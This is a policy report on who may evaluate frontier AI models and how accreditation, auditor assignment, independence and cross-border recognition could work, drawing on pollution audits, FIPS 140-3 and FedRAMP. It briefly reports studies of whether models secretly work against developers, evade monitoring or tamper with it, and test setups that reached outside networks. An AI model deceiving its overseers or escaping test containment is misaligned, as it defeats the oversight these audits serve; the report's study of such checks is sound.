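California law requires large frontier developers to write and follow a safety framework. If a frontier developer hired a British firm in 2029 to check whether it had followed its published framework, the firm would have to register, even if UKAS had accredited it. The firm would pay a fee, list any certifications and accreditations, though it may have none, and submit its operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are reliable. The agency publishes this information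 with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The text does not describe any check of the firm's competence before it receives a registration number.

The rules for the audit itself are stricter. The firm may not take the job if a financial or other interest would be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count. It may not audit a system it helped to design. An auditor who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months may not work on the audit, and nobody working on the audit may negotiate for a job with the developer. The legislature removed a ban in an earlier draft on auditors joining the developer for a year after the audit.

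The firm then gives the developer a report with its results, any deficiencies and the limits of the audit, including gaps in the access it received. It keeps the evidence for ten years. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so a foreign authority could find the firm in the register but would have to ask the developer for the findings. Licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own professional standards. This makes it easier for accounting firms to start doing these audits, although those standards barely cover testing models.

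The audit would show whether the developer ran the tests its framework promised, without repeating them. An organisation that only measures how well a model hacks would probably not have to register, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls and so is probably not carrying out a covered audit. California therefore has compulsory rules for checking procedures but leaves capability testing to the voluntary designation under SB 813.

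Other countries would not automatically recognise a designation from California. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so no state law, including Illinois's AI law SB 315, could commit the United States to accept foreign evaluators in return.

### The White House accord and the clearinghouse proposal

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. "External auditor" could mean anything from an accounting firm that checks whether the board committee met to an organisation like METR that tests the models.

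A day earlier, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research organisation, had published a proposal for deciding who may do such audits. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh ask Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would oversee auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, help to finance them through fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

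The last task sets the proposal apart from every scheme above. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's Code and both California laws, the company chooses its assessor. Accreditation limits the damage, because a lenient assessor risks losing its accreditation, but the assessor still knows that a strict report may lose it the next contract. If auditors were assigned, a developer could not look for a lenient one.

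There is good evidence from another field that assignment helps. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other economists ran a two-year experiment on the private auditors who measure factory pollution. Normally each factory picked and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment alone achieved. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because frontier AI laboratories still struggle to reproduce each other's scores, whereas a second team can easily measure a chimney again.

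The Federation of American Scientists argues for private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. A federal clearinghouse is an odd remedy for this, because if the White House can pressure an agency that tests models, it can probably also pressure one that accredits the testers and assigns their work. The auditors would at least be outside the government, and Congress could inspect the record of assignments for signs that the agency had favoured one of them. The memo also overstates the present problem by saying that AI safety claims rest entirely on developers and the vendors they select, because the British and American institutes test models too.

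Foreign governments would also have to decide whether to recognise accreditation by the clearinghouse. It would be a federal status, like OSHA's approval of electrical laboratories, and would not count under the Global ACI arrangement unless the clearinghouse joined and passed a peer evaluation. Congress could avoid this problem by having ANAB or another signatory accredit the auditors, and leaving the clearinghouse to collect the fees and assign the work.

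### Standards that evaluators write for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose members include METR, has published its own standard, AEF-1, without waiting for governments. It sets out the conditions under which outside evaluators should work, covering their independence from the developer, their access to the model and how open they are about the evaluation.

Readers most often need information on these points. METR, for instance, chose to disclose that OpenAI could block some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. A common standard makes such disclosures easier to compare, and a small evaluator can cite it when a developer offers a restrictive contract.

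However, an evaluator's declaration that it meets the standard is a first-party claim that no accreditation body has checked. Meeting a standard on working conditions also does not show that the evaluator's tests are any good, and evaluators have an interest in requirements they can already meet. The standard may be most useful as a draft for others to work from. California's agency has to consider practices developed by AI auditors when it writes its criteria, and an accreditation body that wanted to apply ISO/IEC 17025 to AI could do the same.

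### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who approves the assessor | What is assessed | Independence rule | Recognition abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Accreditation bodies such as UKAS and RvA | An organisation's management of AI | Impartiality; no consultancy for clients | Between accreditation bodies; governments decide for themselves |
| UK roadmap | Undecided; starts with individual professionals | AI assurance work in general | Code of ethics planned | None yet |
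| EU notified bodies | An EU country's notifying authority | High-risk systems, mainly biometric | Independent of the provider and its competitors | Across the EU; foreign assessors need an Article 39 agreement |
| EU Code of Practice | No authority; the developer chooses | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Evaluator must be external and independent | No formal rule |
| California SB 813 | State agency; criteria due by 2028 | Risks of AI systems and models | No control by the company; pay may not depend on the result | None, but similar reports may count |
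| California AB 1405 | State agency registers, from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | No conflicting interests; no auditing of own work | None; foreign auditors must register |
| White House accord | No known approving body | Companies' controls | Auditor must be external | None |
| Clearinghouse (proposed) | New federal body | AI models and systems | Clearinghouse assigns the auditor | Would have to be arranged |
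| AEF-1 | Evaluators declare compliance themselves | Conditions of an evaluation | Independence from the developer | None |

### Does membership of the recognition arrangement show readiness?

The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in China. In November 2026, its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. One of its 22 indicators covers dispute settlement, cross-border enforcement and the mutual recognition of certification. For this indicator, the researchers recorded whether each country's accreditation body had signed an IAF or ILAC recognition arrangement.

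Membership counts for very little in the result. The researchers sort countries into five tiers, from S at the top to D at the bottom, according to six facts:

1. the accreditation body is a signatory;
2. the country has an agreement with another country on regulating AI;
3. it has a way to handle cross-border complaints about AI;
4. it has taken part in joint investigations or similar cooperation on AI;
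5. its courts or authorities have ruled on a foreign AI provider;
6. it reviews foreign AI services or controls their access to the market.

Tier S requires all six criteria. Tier A requires the fourth and fifth, plus either the third or the sixth. Tier B requires the fourth or fifth, and Tier C requires the third or sixth. A country that has only signed the arrangement is therefore in Tier D, the same tier as a country that has done nothing, while a country outside the arrangement could still reach Tier A.

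That weighting is sensible, because membership hardly distinguishes these countries. All or nearly all of the 24, from Australia to Ethiopia, probably have an accreditation body that signed one of the arrangements, but World Internet Conference researchers placed fewer than 30% of them in Tiers S and A on this indicator. If membership made a country ready to recognise AI assessments, that share should have been far higher. The comparison is loose because the tiers mostly measure enforcement against foreign companies, and a country can enforce its rules well without accepting foreign test reports.

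The Mythos case is a better test. The accreditation bodies of the UK and of EU countries such as the Czech Republic were in the arrangement when UK AISI published its results in April 2026. Membership did not help ENISA use the results, because no accreditation body had accredited the British test and no EU law referred to it. ENISA spent months negotiating its own access instead. The index's membership data can also be out of date, because it relies on the old IAF and ILAC lists. Those lists included the German accreditation body, which had still not joined the new arrangement in the spring.

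A more relevant fact in the index, under independent verification, is whether the national accreditation body accredits certifiers of AI management systems. A country where it does has assessors who know something about AI, and that fact alone is enough for Tier B on that indicator. But the certification is to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how companies are run. To find out whether a country is ready to recognise tests of frontier models, a researcher would have to ask whether its accreditation body has accredited any laboratory for a named AI test, whether a law or regulator there accepts reports from foreign laboratories accredited for the same test, and whether its laboratories have compared results with others. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the answer to the first question is probably no, even in the UK and the US.

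## Could accredited private evaluators replace the state institutes?

Accredited private evaluators could not replace the state institutes today. There are too few of them, and they can test unreleased models only as long as the developers allow it. They would also need a government's permission to run tests that rely on classified information. Accreditation could show that an evaluator is competent and manages its conflicts of interest, but it would not provide staff, access to models or classified information.

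### A plan for private auditing

The most detailed plan for a mainly private system is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It proposes that independent firms and non-profits use developers' confidential information to check their claims about safety and security. Governments would set minimum requirements for the auditors, supervise them and punish negligent ones. The paper argues that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and that private auditing would stop any single institution from gaining too much power over AI.

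Several of the authors work for organisations that would gain from such a system, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their claim that private auditors would do this work better than governments deserves some suspicion. Their account of current private testing is easier to believe because it is unflattering to their own field.

The authors want auditors to examine whole companies, since an accurate test of one model can still mislead. A developer might sell a well-protected chatbot while its own staff use a more capable version without filters, or it might loosen the filters a week after the test. The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit could have missed:

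| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; full safety documents; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
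| 3: high | Several years | All models, including their weights; any process, decision or relevant employee | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus checks on hardware and inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They considered level 1 achievable at the time of writing, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. By their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, the US centre's entire budget of $10 million would pay for at most ten level 2 audits a year. The leading developers could easily afford such audits, so the harder questions are who would do them and on what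 terms.

From level 2 upwards, the auditors would need accreditation under a proposed programme for frontier AI. Its oversight body would be modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Other countries would not automatically recognise this accreditation, or the status that the proposed federal clearinghouse would grant.

### Staff and expertise

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations, including the state institutes, had only "a few hundred" full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, was larger than both together. Private evaluators could take over its work quickly only by hiring its staff, which would not increase the total number of experts.

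More funding could expand private evaluation. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, more than twice UK AISI's reported funding. But a consulting firm can probably raise its budget faster than it can train people to test frontier models, and meanwhile it will compete with the institutes and developers for staff.

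Private evaluators have expertise in narrow areas. Apollo Research concentrates on whether models deceive people, and SecureBio on biological risks. A full audit would need several such specialists, so under the plan a lead auditor hires the others and takes responsibility for the result. ISO/IEC 17025 similarly allows a laboratory to use outside providers if it checks their competence and identifies their results in its report. UK AISI has many of these specialisms in one organisation, which makes it easier for experts in one field to notice something that matters to another, for example when its hacking experts find something relevant to its biologists.

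### Access to models and records

Brundage and colleagues found that until recently most private evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as a customer could. Deeper access before release went mainly to the British and American institutes, and in a few pilots to METR and Apollo Research. Even the basic access was unreliable, because some developers switched to a weaker version of the model when their servers were overloaded and did not tell the evaluators. An evaluator could then have published a score for a model it had not tested.

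Evaluators also get little time. In a disclosure described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio said OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. It got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An accredited laboratory in SecureBio's position would have to narrow its conclusions or decline the work, but its accreditation would not oblige the developer to wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

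In September 2026 two developers promised outside evaluators much better access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to have them work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, these "embedded" evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model's training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. They could therefore check, for instance, whether the published report left out a worrying internal test result, which an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't do.

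Anthropic began to carry out the pledge within weeks. Besides hiring Accenture, it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, objected that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He contrasted this with large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners. His comparison is fair, but because the six may look almost anywhere, they can still concentrate on the areas that seem riskiest.

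OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is assessing alignment (whether a model does as it should) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consultancy than independent assessment, although it will publish its findings.

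Critics complained that this was not what Altman had promised. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). NPR also reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. The restriction on conversations supports this conclusion,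 since employees do not normally need permission to talk to each other.

A private evaluator now sees much more of Anthropic than an ordinary pre-release test would show. It may also be less exposed to disputes between governments. Anthropic reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to American evaluators while withholding it from UK AISI at the White House's request. But both pledges are voluntary, and a company that grants this access can withdraw it.

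### Who pays, and who controls the report?

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. According to METR's *Featured Research*, developers give it access and tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

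Other evaluators rely on a mix of charitable grants and payments from developers. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, works for developers and has raised money from venture capital firms, including Sequoia Capital, which has also invested in OpenAI. An accreditation assessor would want to know what prevents such an investor from influencing the test results.

Accenture's position is the most awkward. Anthropic pays it directly, though Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to companies. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers said in a letter quoted by AFP that embedded evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture appears not to meet this condition.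 Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before its collapse, had a similar conflict, because Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards against this kind of dependence:

- lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit discloses theirs;
- a firm earns no large part of its income from any one client, and keeps auditing separate from consulting;
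- people wait for a set period before they move between an auditor and a developer;
- contracts follow standard terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor;
- fees never depend on the findings, and at level 3 the money comes from someone other than the audited company.

The last rule would bar Accenture from doing a level 3 audit of Anthropic while Anthropic pays for it. METR could do one if it keeps using its own funds. The rule on income would be hard for any specialist to follow. Auditors in other fields often treat 10% or 15% of income from one client as a warning sign. A firm that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each. The authors accept that the threshold for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors may need clients outside frontier AI.

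Developers' control over publication has varied a lot, even with the same evaluator. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR had more freedom in the review of several developers described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, without asking for approval. But any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, and each could remove non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

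METR can now publish its work at Anthropic without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Readers still need to know whether the redactions hide anything important. METR partly addressed this in its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report by reading the document with and without redactions and commenting on what the company had chosen to redact. Any accreditation scheme could require this with little extra effort.

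### What happened when companies stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter is an experiment in Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's environmental regulator on 473 factories. For 233 of these, chosen at random, pollution auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central pool. The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

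Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. In response, the factories they audited cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories cut the most.

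These results suggest that accreditation alone would not be enough. The auditors misreported even though the regulator had certified their qualifications. Firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so a lack of skill does not explain the false readings. An accreditation assessor would have had a reasonable chance of catching this misreporting, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to keep their original records, and accreditation bodies compare laboratories' results. But accreditation would not have removed the auditors' incentive to please their clients.

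Frontier AI testing differs from Gujarat's factory audits in two important ways. A court had made audits compulsory for Gujarat's more polluting factories, so they could not refuse one. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could withdraw unless a law prevented it. Gujarat also had enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful. If only three organisations can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge and one has a conflict of interest, a clearinghouse like the one proposed to Congress would have only two to choose from. A central pool of money would still help, because an evaluator would not lose its fee after a harsh report.

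### Secure facilities and the Irregular incidents

An evaluator that works with unreleased models has to protect them from theft and keep them from doing damage during the tests. In 2026, misconfigured tests involving Irregular reached outside companies' systems. UK AISI had a comparable failure in July, so neither private nor public ownership seems to protect against such failures.

Accreditation assessors might have caught the fault at Irregular, but, as at UK AISI, they could easily have missed a wrong network setting in one test. They would have been more likely to notice a missing procedure. For example, before each run, staff can try to reach an outside address from inside the test network, and stop if they succeed. If Irregular had no such check, an assessor who understood AI agents should have asked why. If it had one, the assessor could have looked at the records to see whether staff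 did it.

In a joint test, where the developer supplies part of the environment and the evaluator supplies the rest, each may also assume that the other has checked the internet connection. ISO/IEC 17025 does address this weakness, by making laboratories responsible for suitable conditions even in facilities they do not permanently control. An accredited evaluator would therefore have to check the developer's part too, or refuse to start the test.

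Protecting a developer's secrets is easier, because other industries have had to solve the same problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the most sensitive material. The evaluator also has to keep its test questions from the developer. Software can protect both sides' secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with specially protected chips, but only on small systems that Anthropic does not sell. Until this method works on frontier models, an evaluator that uses the developer's own computers has to rely partly on the developer's promise not to look at the questions.

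### Clearance and classified knowledge

Private organisations can handle classified information, as defence contractors routinely do. In the United States, a company needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for one. Officials check whether foreigners own or control the company, and its staff need personal clearances.

Security clearance makes a private evaluator dependent on the government that grants it. That government decides what the evaluator may see, can withdraw the clearance, and can stop the evaluator from publishing anything that would reveal classified facts. A firm that people value for its political independence would lose some of it.

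Some tests don't need such knowledge. An evaluator needs good hackers and a realistic network to find out whether a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network. Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme, because American law treats information about their design as classified from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. An evaluator without clearance could not lawfully hold the answers needed to mark the model. Biology lies in between, because SecureBio can use published science to test what a model knows about dangerous viruses, but it might not know which missing step has held back a particular hostile state.

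Brundage and colleagues concede much of this point. They write that auditors at level 4 will probably need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. Their case for private auditing therefore applies mostly to the three lower levels.

### Who would be liable for a missed danger?

Brundage and colleagues worry that the risk of lawsuits will lead evaluators, which have far less money than developers, to refuse to audit the riskiest models. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 for an audit and reports no serious problem, and criminals then use the model in an attack that causes $1 billion of damage. If the victims sue the evaluator as well as the developer, the claim would be 2,000 times the audit fee. A developer could also sue over a critical report that made its share price fall.

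One proposal is to give legal protection to evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided that victims can still hold someone responsible. The limits would be hard to set. If the protection is too broad, evaluators lose a reason to be careful, and if it is too narrow, the most dangerous models go without an audit. Accreditation could help by giving courts a definition of established practice, but it would not ensure that an evaluator could pay a claim. ISO/IEC 17025 does not require laboratories to carry liability insurance, although the standards for inspection and certification bodies require those bodies to cover their liabilities.

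State institutes are less exposed to lawsuits than private evaluators. For example, people generally cannot sue the US government for damages over a misleading statement. The American centre can therefore test a very dangerous model without risking bankruptcy, but someone who relied on a careless report would probably get no compensation.

### The case for each side

Private evaluators can grow as demand grows, while a state institute has to wait for its next budget. They can also work in several countries at once. One evaluator could test the same model for the authorities of Germany, Brazil and Japan, which would otherwise each need their own institute or have to rely on another country's.

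Private evaluators are less exposed to political direction than state institutes, which proved valuable in 2026. In June, officials reportedly told the American centre to pause its public reports, and it then published little about the dangers of American models. METR kept publishing, releasing a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and a review of part of Anthropic's risk report in October. To stop METR, the White House would have had to pressure the developers or go to court.

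Supporters of the state institutes can point out that the institutes have classified knowledge and take no fees from the developers they test. The institutes also have a public duty, which matters most when nobody would pay for a test. Z.ai had little reason to hire an American evaluator to look for weaknesses in GLM-5.2, and no customer had to ask Z.ai for an audit, since anyone could download the model, but the American centre tested it anyway. Parliament can also question the head of UK AISI, as a committee did in September, whereas METR's staff can usually decline to appear.

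The case for relying on private evaluators is therefore stronger in the United States than in Britain. In the United States, they now tell the public more about American models than the government does, and the public would know much less without them. In Britain, the institute still publishes, employs more specialists than the best-known private evaluators, and takes no money from developers. Replacing it with accredited firms would give up much of this for independence from a government that, as far as outsiders know, has not interfered with its findings.

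### Would another country trust them?

Suppose Brazil wants to know whether an American model is safe enough for its banks, and the only report comes from a private evaluator in California whose staff hold American security clearances. Even if the evaluator is honest and highly skilled, it cannot show Brazil the classified part of its evidence, and its staff could lose their clearances if it angered the US government.

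How much Brazil trusts an American evaluator's report should depend on what the report concludes. If the evaluator finds that an American model is dangerous, Brazil can believe it fairly readily, because neither the developer nor the US government had much to gain from that finding. Brazil should be more cautious if the evaluator finds no danger. For a Chinese model, a good result from the same evaluator would be more convincing than a bad one.

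There are few private alternatives to the state institutes. The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind AEF-1, are all in the United States and Britain. Brundage and colleagues list other obstacles to auditing across borders, including laws on where data may be stored, export controls that limit what foreigners may see, and evaluators who do not know a company's language or culture. They are not aware of any outside organisation that has tested a Chinese model before its release.

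Their remedy is to involve several governments. Different countries would appoint members of the oversight body's board, and teams for the highest level of audit might include people from more than one country. Accreditation under the Global ACI arrangement would also reassure Brazil about the evaluator's competence in its unclassified tests. But Brazil still could not learn from either measure whether the evaluator had left something out to protect its clearance. To find out, it would need a second report from an evaluator whose clearance and income did not depend on the United States, and an American developer would have to agree to give that evaluator access.

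## Can governments and accredited laboratories divide the work?

Governments and accredited assessors already divide the work of checking encryption products and cloud services. Private firms examine the product, and a government office decides whether to approve it. A similar arrangement could cover much of frontier AI testing and give foreign authorities more results they could use. But the encryption programme has been slow, and the cloud programme has approved a product its own reviewers doubted. Neither programme shows how an outsider could trust a classified test.

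### How an encryption product gets its certificate

The United States and Canada have shared a programme for validating encryption since July 1995. Before that, each government office judged encryption products for itself, without common requirements, so every office needed some expertise and manufacturers had to support repeated evaluations. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes the shared programme, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme validates cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that do the encryption, such as a chip in a USB drive. Modules have to meet FIPS 140-3, a US federal standard that takes most of its requirements from two ISO/IEC standards.

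Suppose a company wants to sell an encrypted USB drive to the US tax agency. The drive's module goes through these steps:

1. The company chooses an accredited laboratory and gives it the module, the documents and the source code.
2. The laboratory tests the module. The test standard breaks the requirements into statements that must be true of the module, and for each one it lists the evidence the company must supply and the checks the tester must do.
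3. If the module fails a check, the laboratory tells the company, which fixes the module and sends it back.
4. Once the module passes everything, the laboratory sends the government its report and a signed letter recommending validation. NIST collects a fee.
5. Government reviewers look for common mistakes, then study the report in full and send the laboratory their comments. If the laboratory takes more than 90 days to answer, they put the module on hold, and after 180 days they can drop it.
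6. When the reviewers have no more comments, the programme issues a certificate and publishes the exact version of the module that it covers.

The government reviewers normally work from the report and do not repeat the tests, so they depend heavily on the laboratories. NVLAP, the accreditation body within NIST, accredits the laboratories. Staff from the validation programme serve as technical assessors and set an exam of about 100 questions that every tester must pass. A laboratory may not test a module that it designed, built or has a stake in. After validation, anyone who thinks a module does not meet the requirements can write to the programme. The laboratory that tested the module responds first, but the government makes the final decision.

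An AI programme would have to differ in one way, by requiring laboratories to report failures as well as passes. Laboratories now face penalties for submitting a module that does not conform, so the government usually learns only of modules that passed. This does little harm with a USB drive, because nobody has bought the faulty version. But an AI developer's staff may already be using a model that failed, and a model that passes on the third attempt may have learned the test.

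### What the two governments accept from each other

The United States and Canada reach a joint verdict on most modules rather than exchanging separate ones, and each country gives that verdict a different legal effect. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they need encryption, and NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as unencrypted. Canada recommends validated modules to its departments. Canada also relies on laboratories that an American body has accredited.

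If a country's laws prevent it from sending product information abroad, its own authority reviews the module alone and, where applicable, presents the certificate to the other for signature. NIST alone reviews modules covered by the US arms export rules (ITAR) and signs their certificates. The space for the Canadian signature reads "Not Applicable – ITAR", and the public list leaves out the module's name. So even close allies with a 30-year-old joint programme stop sharing a decision when one of them can't see the evidence.

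The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* warns that the certificate does not cover the module's supply chain or the manufacturer's reliability, reputation or ownership, so buyers have to judge these for themselves.

### The queue

NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows 182 modules in the government's part of the process on 24 November 2026. Only 12 were waiting for a review to begin, though four of those, all from the chip maker SK hynix, had been waiting for at least 11 months. The list had 295 modules on 28 June, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) from sec-certs, a site that tracks security certificates.

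One Amazon module spent at least 377 days on the list, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It waited 329 of those days for a review to start, and the review and exchange of comments took 48 days. An Intel module waited 250 days out of at least 341, according to its sec-certs entry.

The laboratories had finished their work by then, and a shortage of government reviewers caused the delay. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the testing firm Lightship Security, estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff. He counted 236 modules in process and seven validations in August and September 2025. At that rate, the programme would have needed more than five years to clear the list, so it must have sped up a great deal since.

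The programme had already tried a faster route in 2024, when it issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review. These were valid for two years instead of five. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), from another testing laboratory, atsec, described the queue as "much improved", but Lawlor saw no significant effect on waiting times.

Delays like these can leave users less safe. All certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, while many replacements were still in the queue. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's cloud security programme, told affected cloud companies that they could switch to an approved module, keep the old one and track it as an open vulnerability, or adopt the new one before it was certified.

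A frontier model could be obsolete before its review began if it had to wait as long as the Amazon module did. But an AI programme would have far fewer products to review. UK AISI had tested a little over 30 models by October 2025, a small fraction of the number of encryption modules in process at one time. A government could probably avoid a long queue if it hired enough reviewers before it made the tests compulsory.

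### FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is meant to spare US agencies from each having to examine the same cloud service from scratch. A cloud company hires an accredited assessor, which checks the service against the government's security requirements and writes a report. Officials review the report and decide whether to authorise the service. Under a 2022 law, other agencies should presume that an authorised service's security assessment is adequate for their own use, though each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service. Recognition between agencies of one government should be much easier than recognition between countries.

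It has still gone wrong. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that government reviewers complained in late 2024 that Microsoft had not provided proper security documentation for GCC High, its cloud service for sensitive government data. This left them with a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the service anyway, after years of such concerns.

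The assessors may have known about the problem much earlier. Kiteworks' *The Federal Government Just Told You Its Cloud Security Process Is Broken*, a blog post by a security software company, says that in 2020 both of Microsoft's assessors privately told FedRAMP they could not get the information they needed, but left this out of their official reports. FedRAMP later put one of them, Kratos, on a corrective action plan for not pressing Microsoft hard enough.

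If this account is right, the assessors were competent enough to see that they lacked evidence, but were reluctant to say so in writing about a client that paid them. Gujarat's pollution auditors had a similar incentive. The government made the final decision on GCC High and approved it despite knowing about the missing evidence. Giving a government the final decision therefore helps only if its officials are willing to refuse approval.

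Oversight can also weaken after approval. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that agencies fully monitored only three of the eight cloud systems it reviewed. Most agencies had a plan for continuous monitoring, but they did not always review what the cloud company sent them. If a frontier model changes every few weeks, a government that tested it carefully before release but then stopped reading the reports would soon know little about the version people were using.

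### Research centres as a check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposed an arrangement modelled on FedRAMP for the classified benchmark that Executive Order 14409 created. It argues that outside experts cannot catch mistakes because the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it.

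The defence department would therefore designate some federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are organisations that universities or non-profit companies run mainly or entirely for the government. The proposal names four:

- the MITRE National Security Engineering Center;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory;
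- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

The centres would assess the "evaluation standards", which suggests they would check the benchmark itself. But the proposal also places them between the developers and the cleared federal agencies that would still make the final decision, so they might assess individual models too.

These centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assess. That would remove the conflict of interest that affects FedRAMP. The centres also have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

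Time could be the tighter limit. The government can have a covered model for 30 days, so if a centre needed ten of them, the NSA would have to finish its own work in 20. The two could work in parallel, but the centre would then have less opportunity to check the NSA's finished work. Checking the benchmark once, before any model arrives, would avoid most of this delay.

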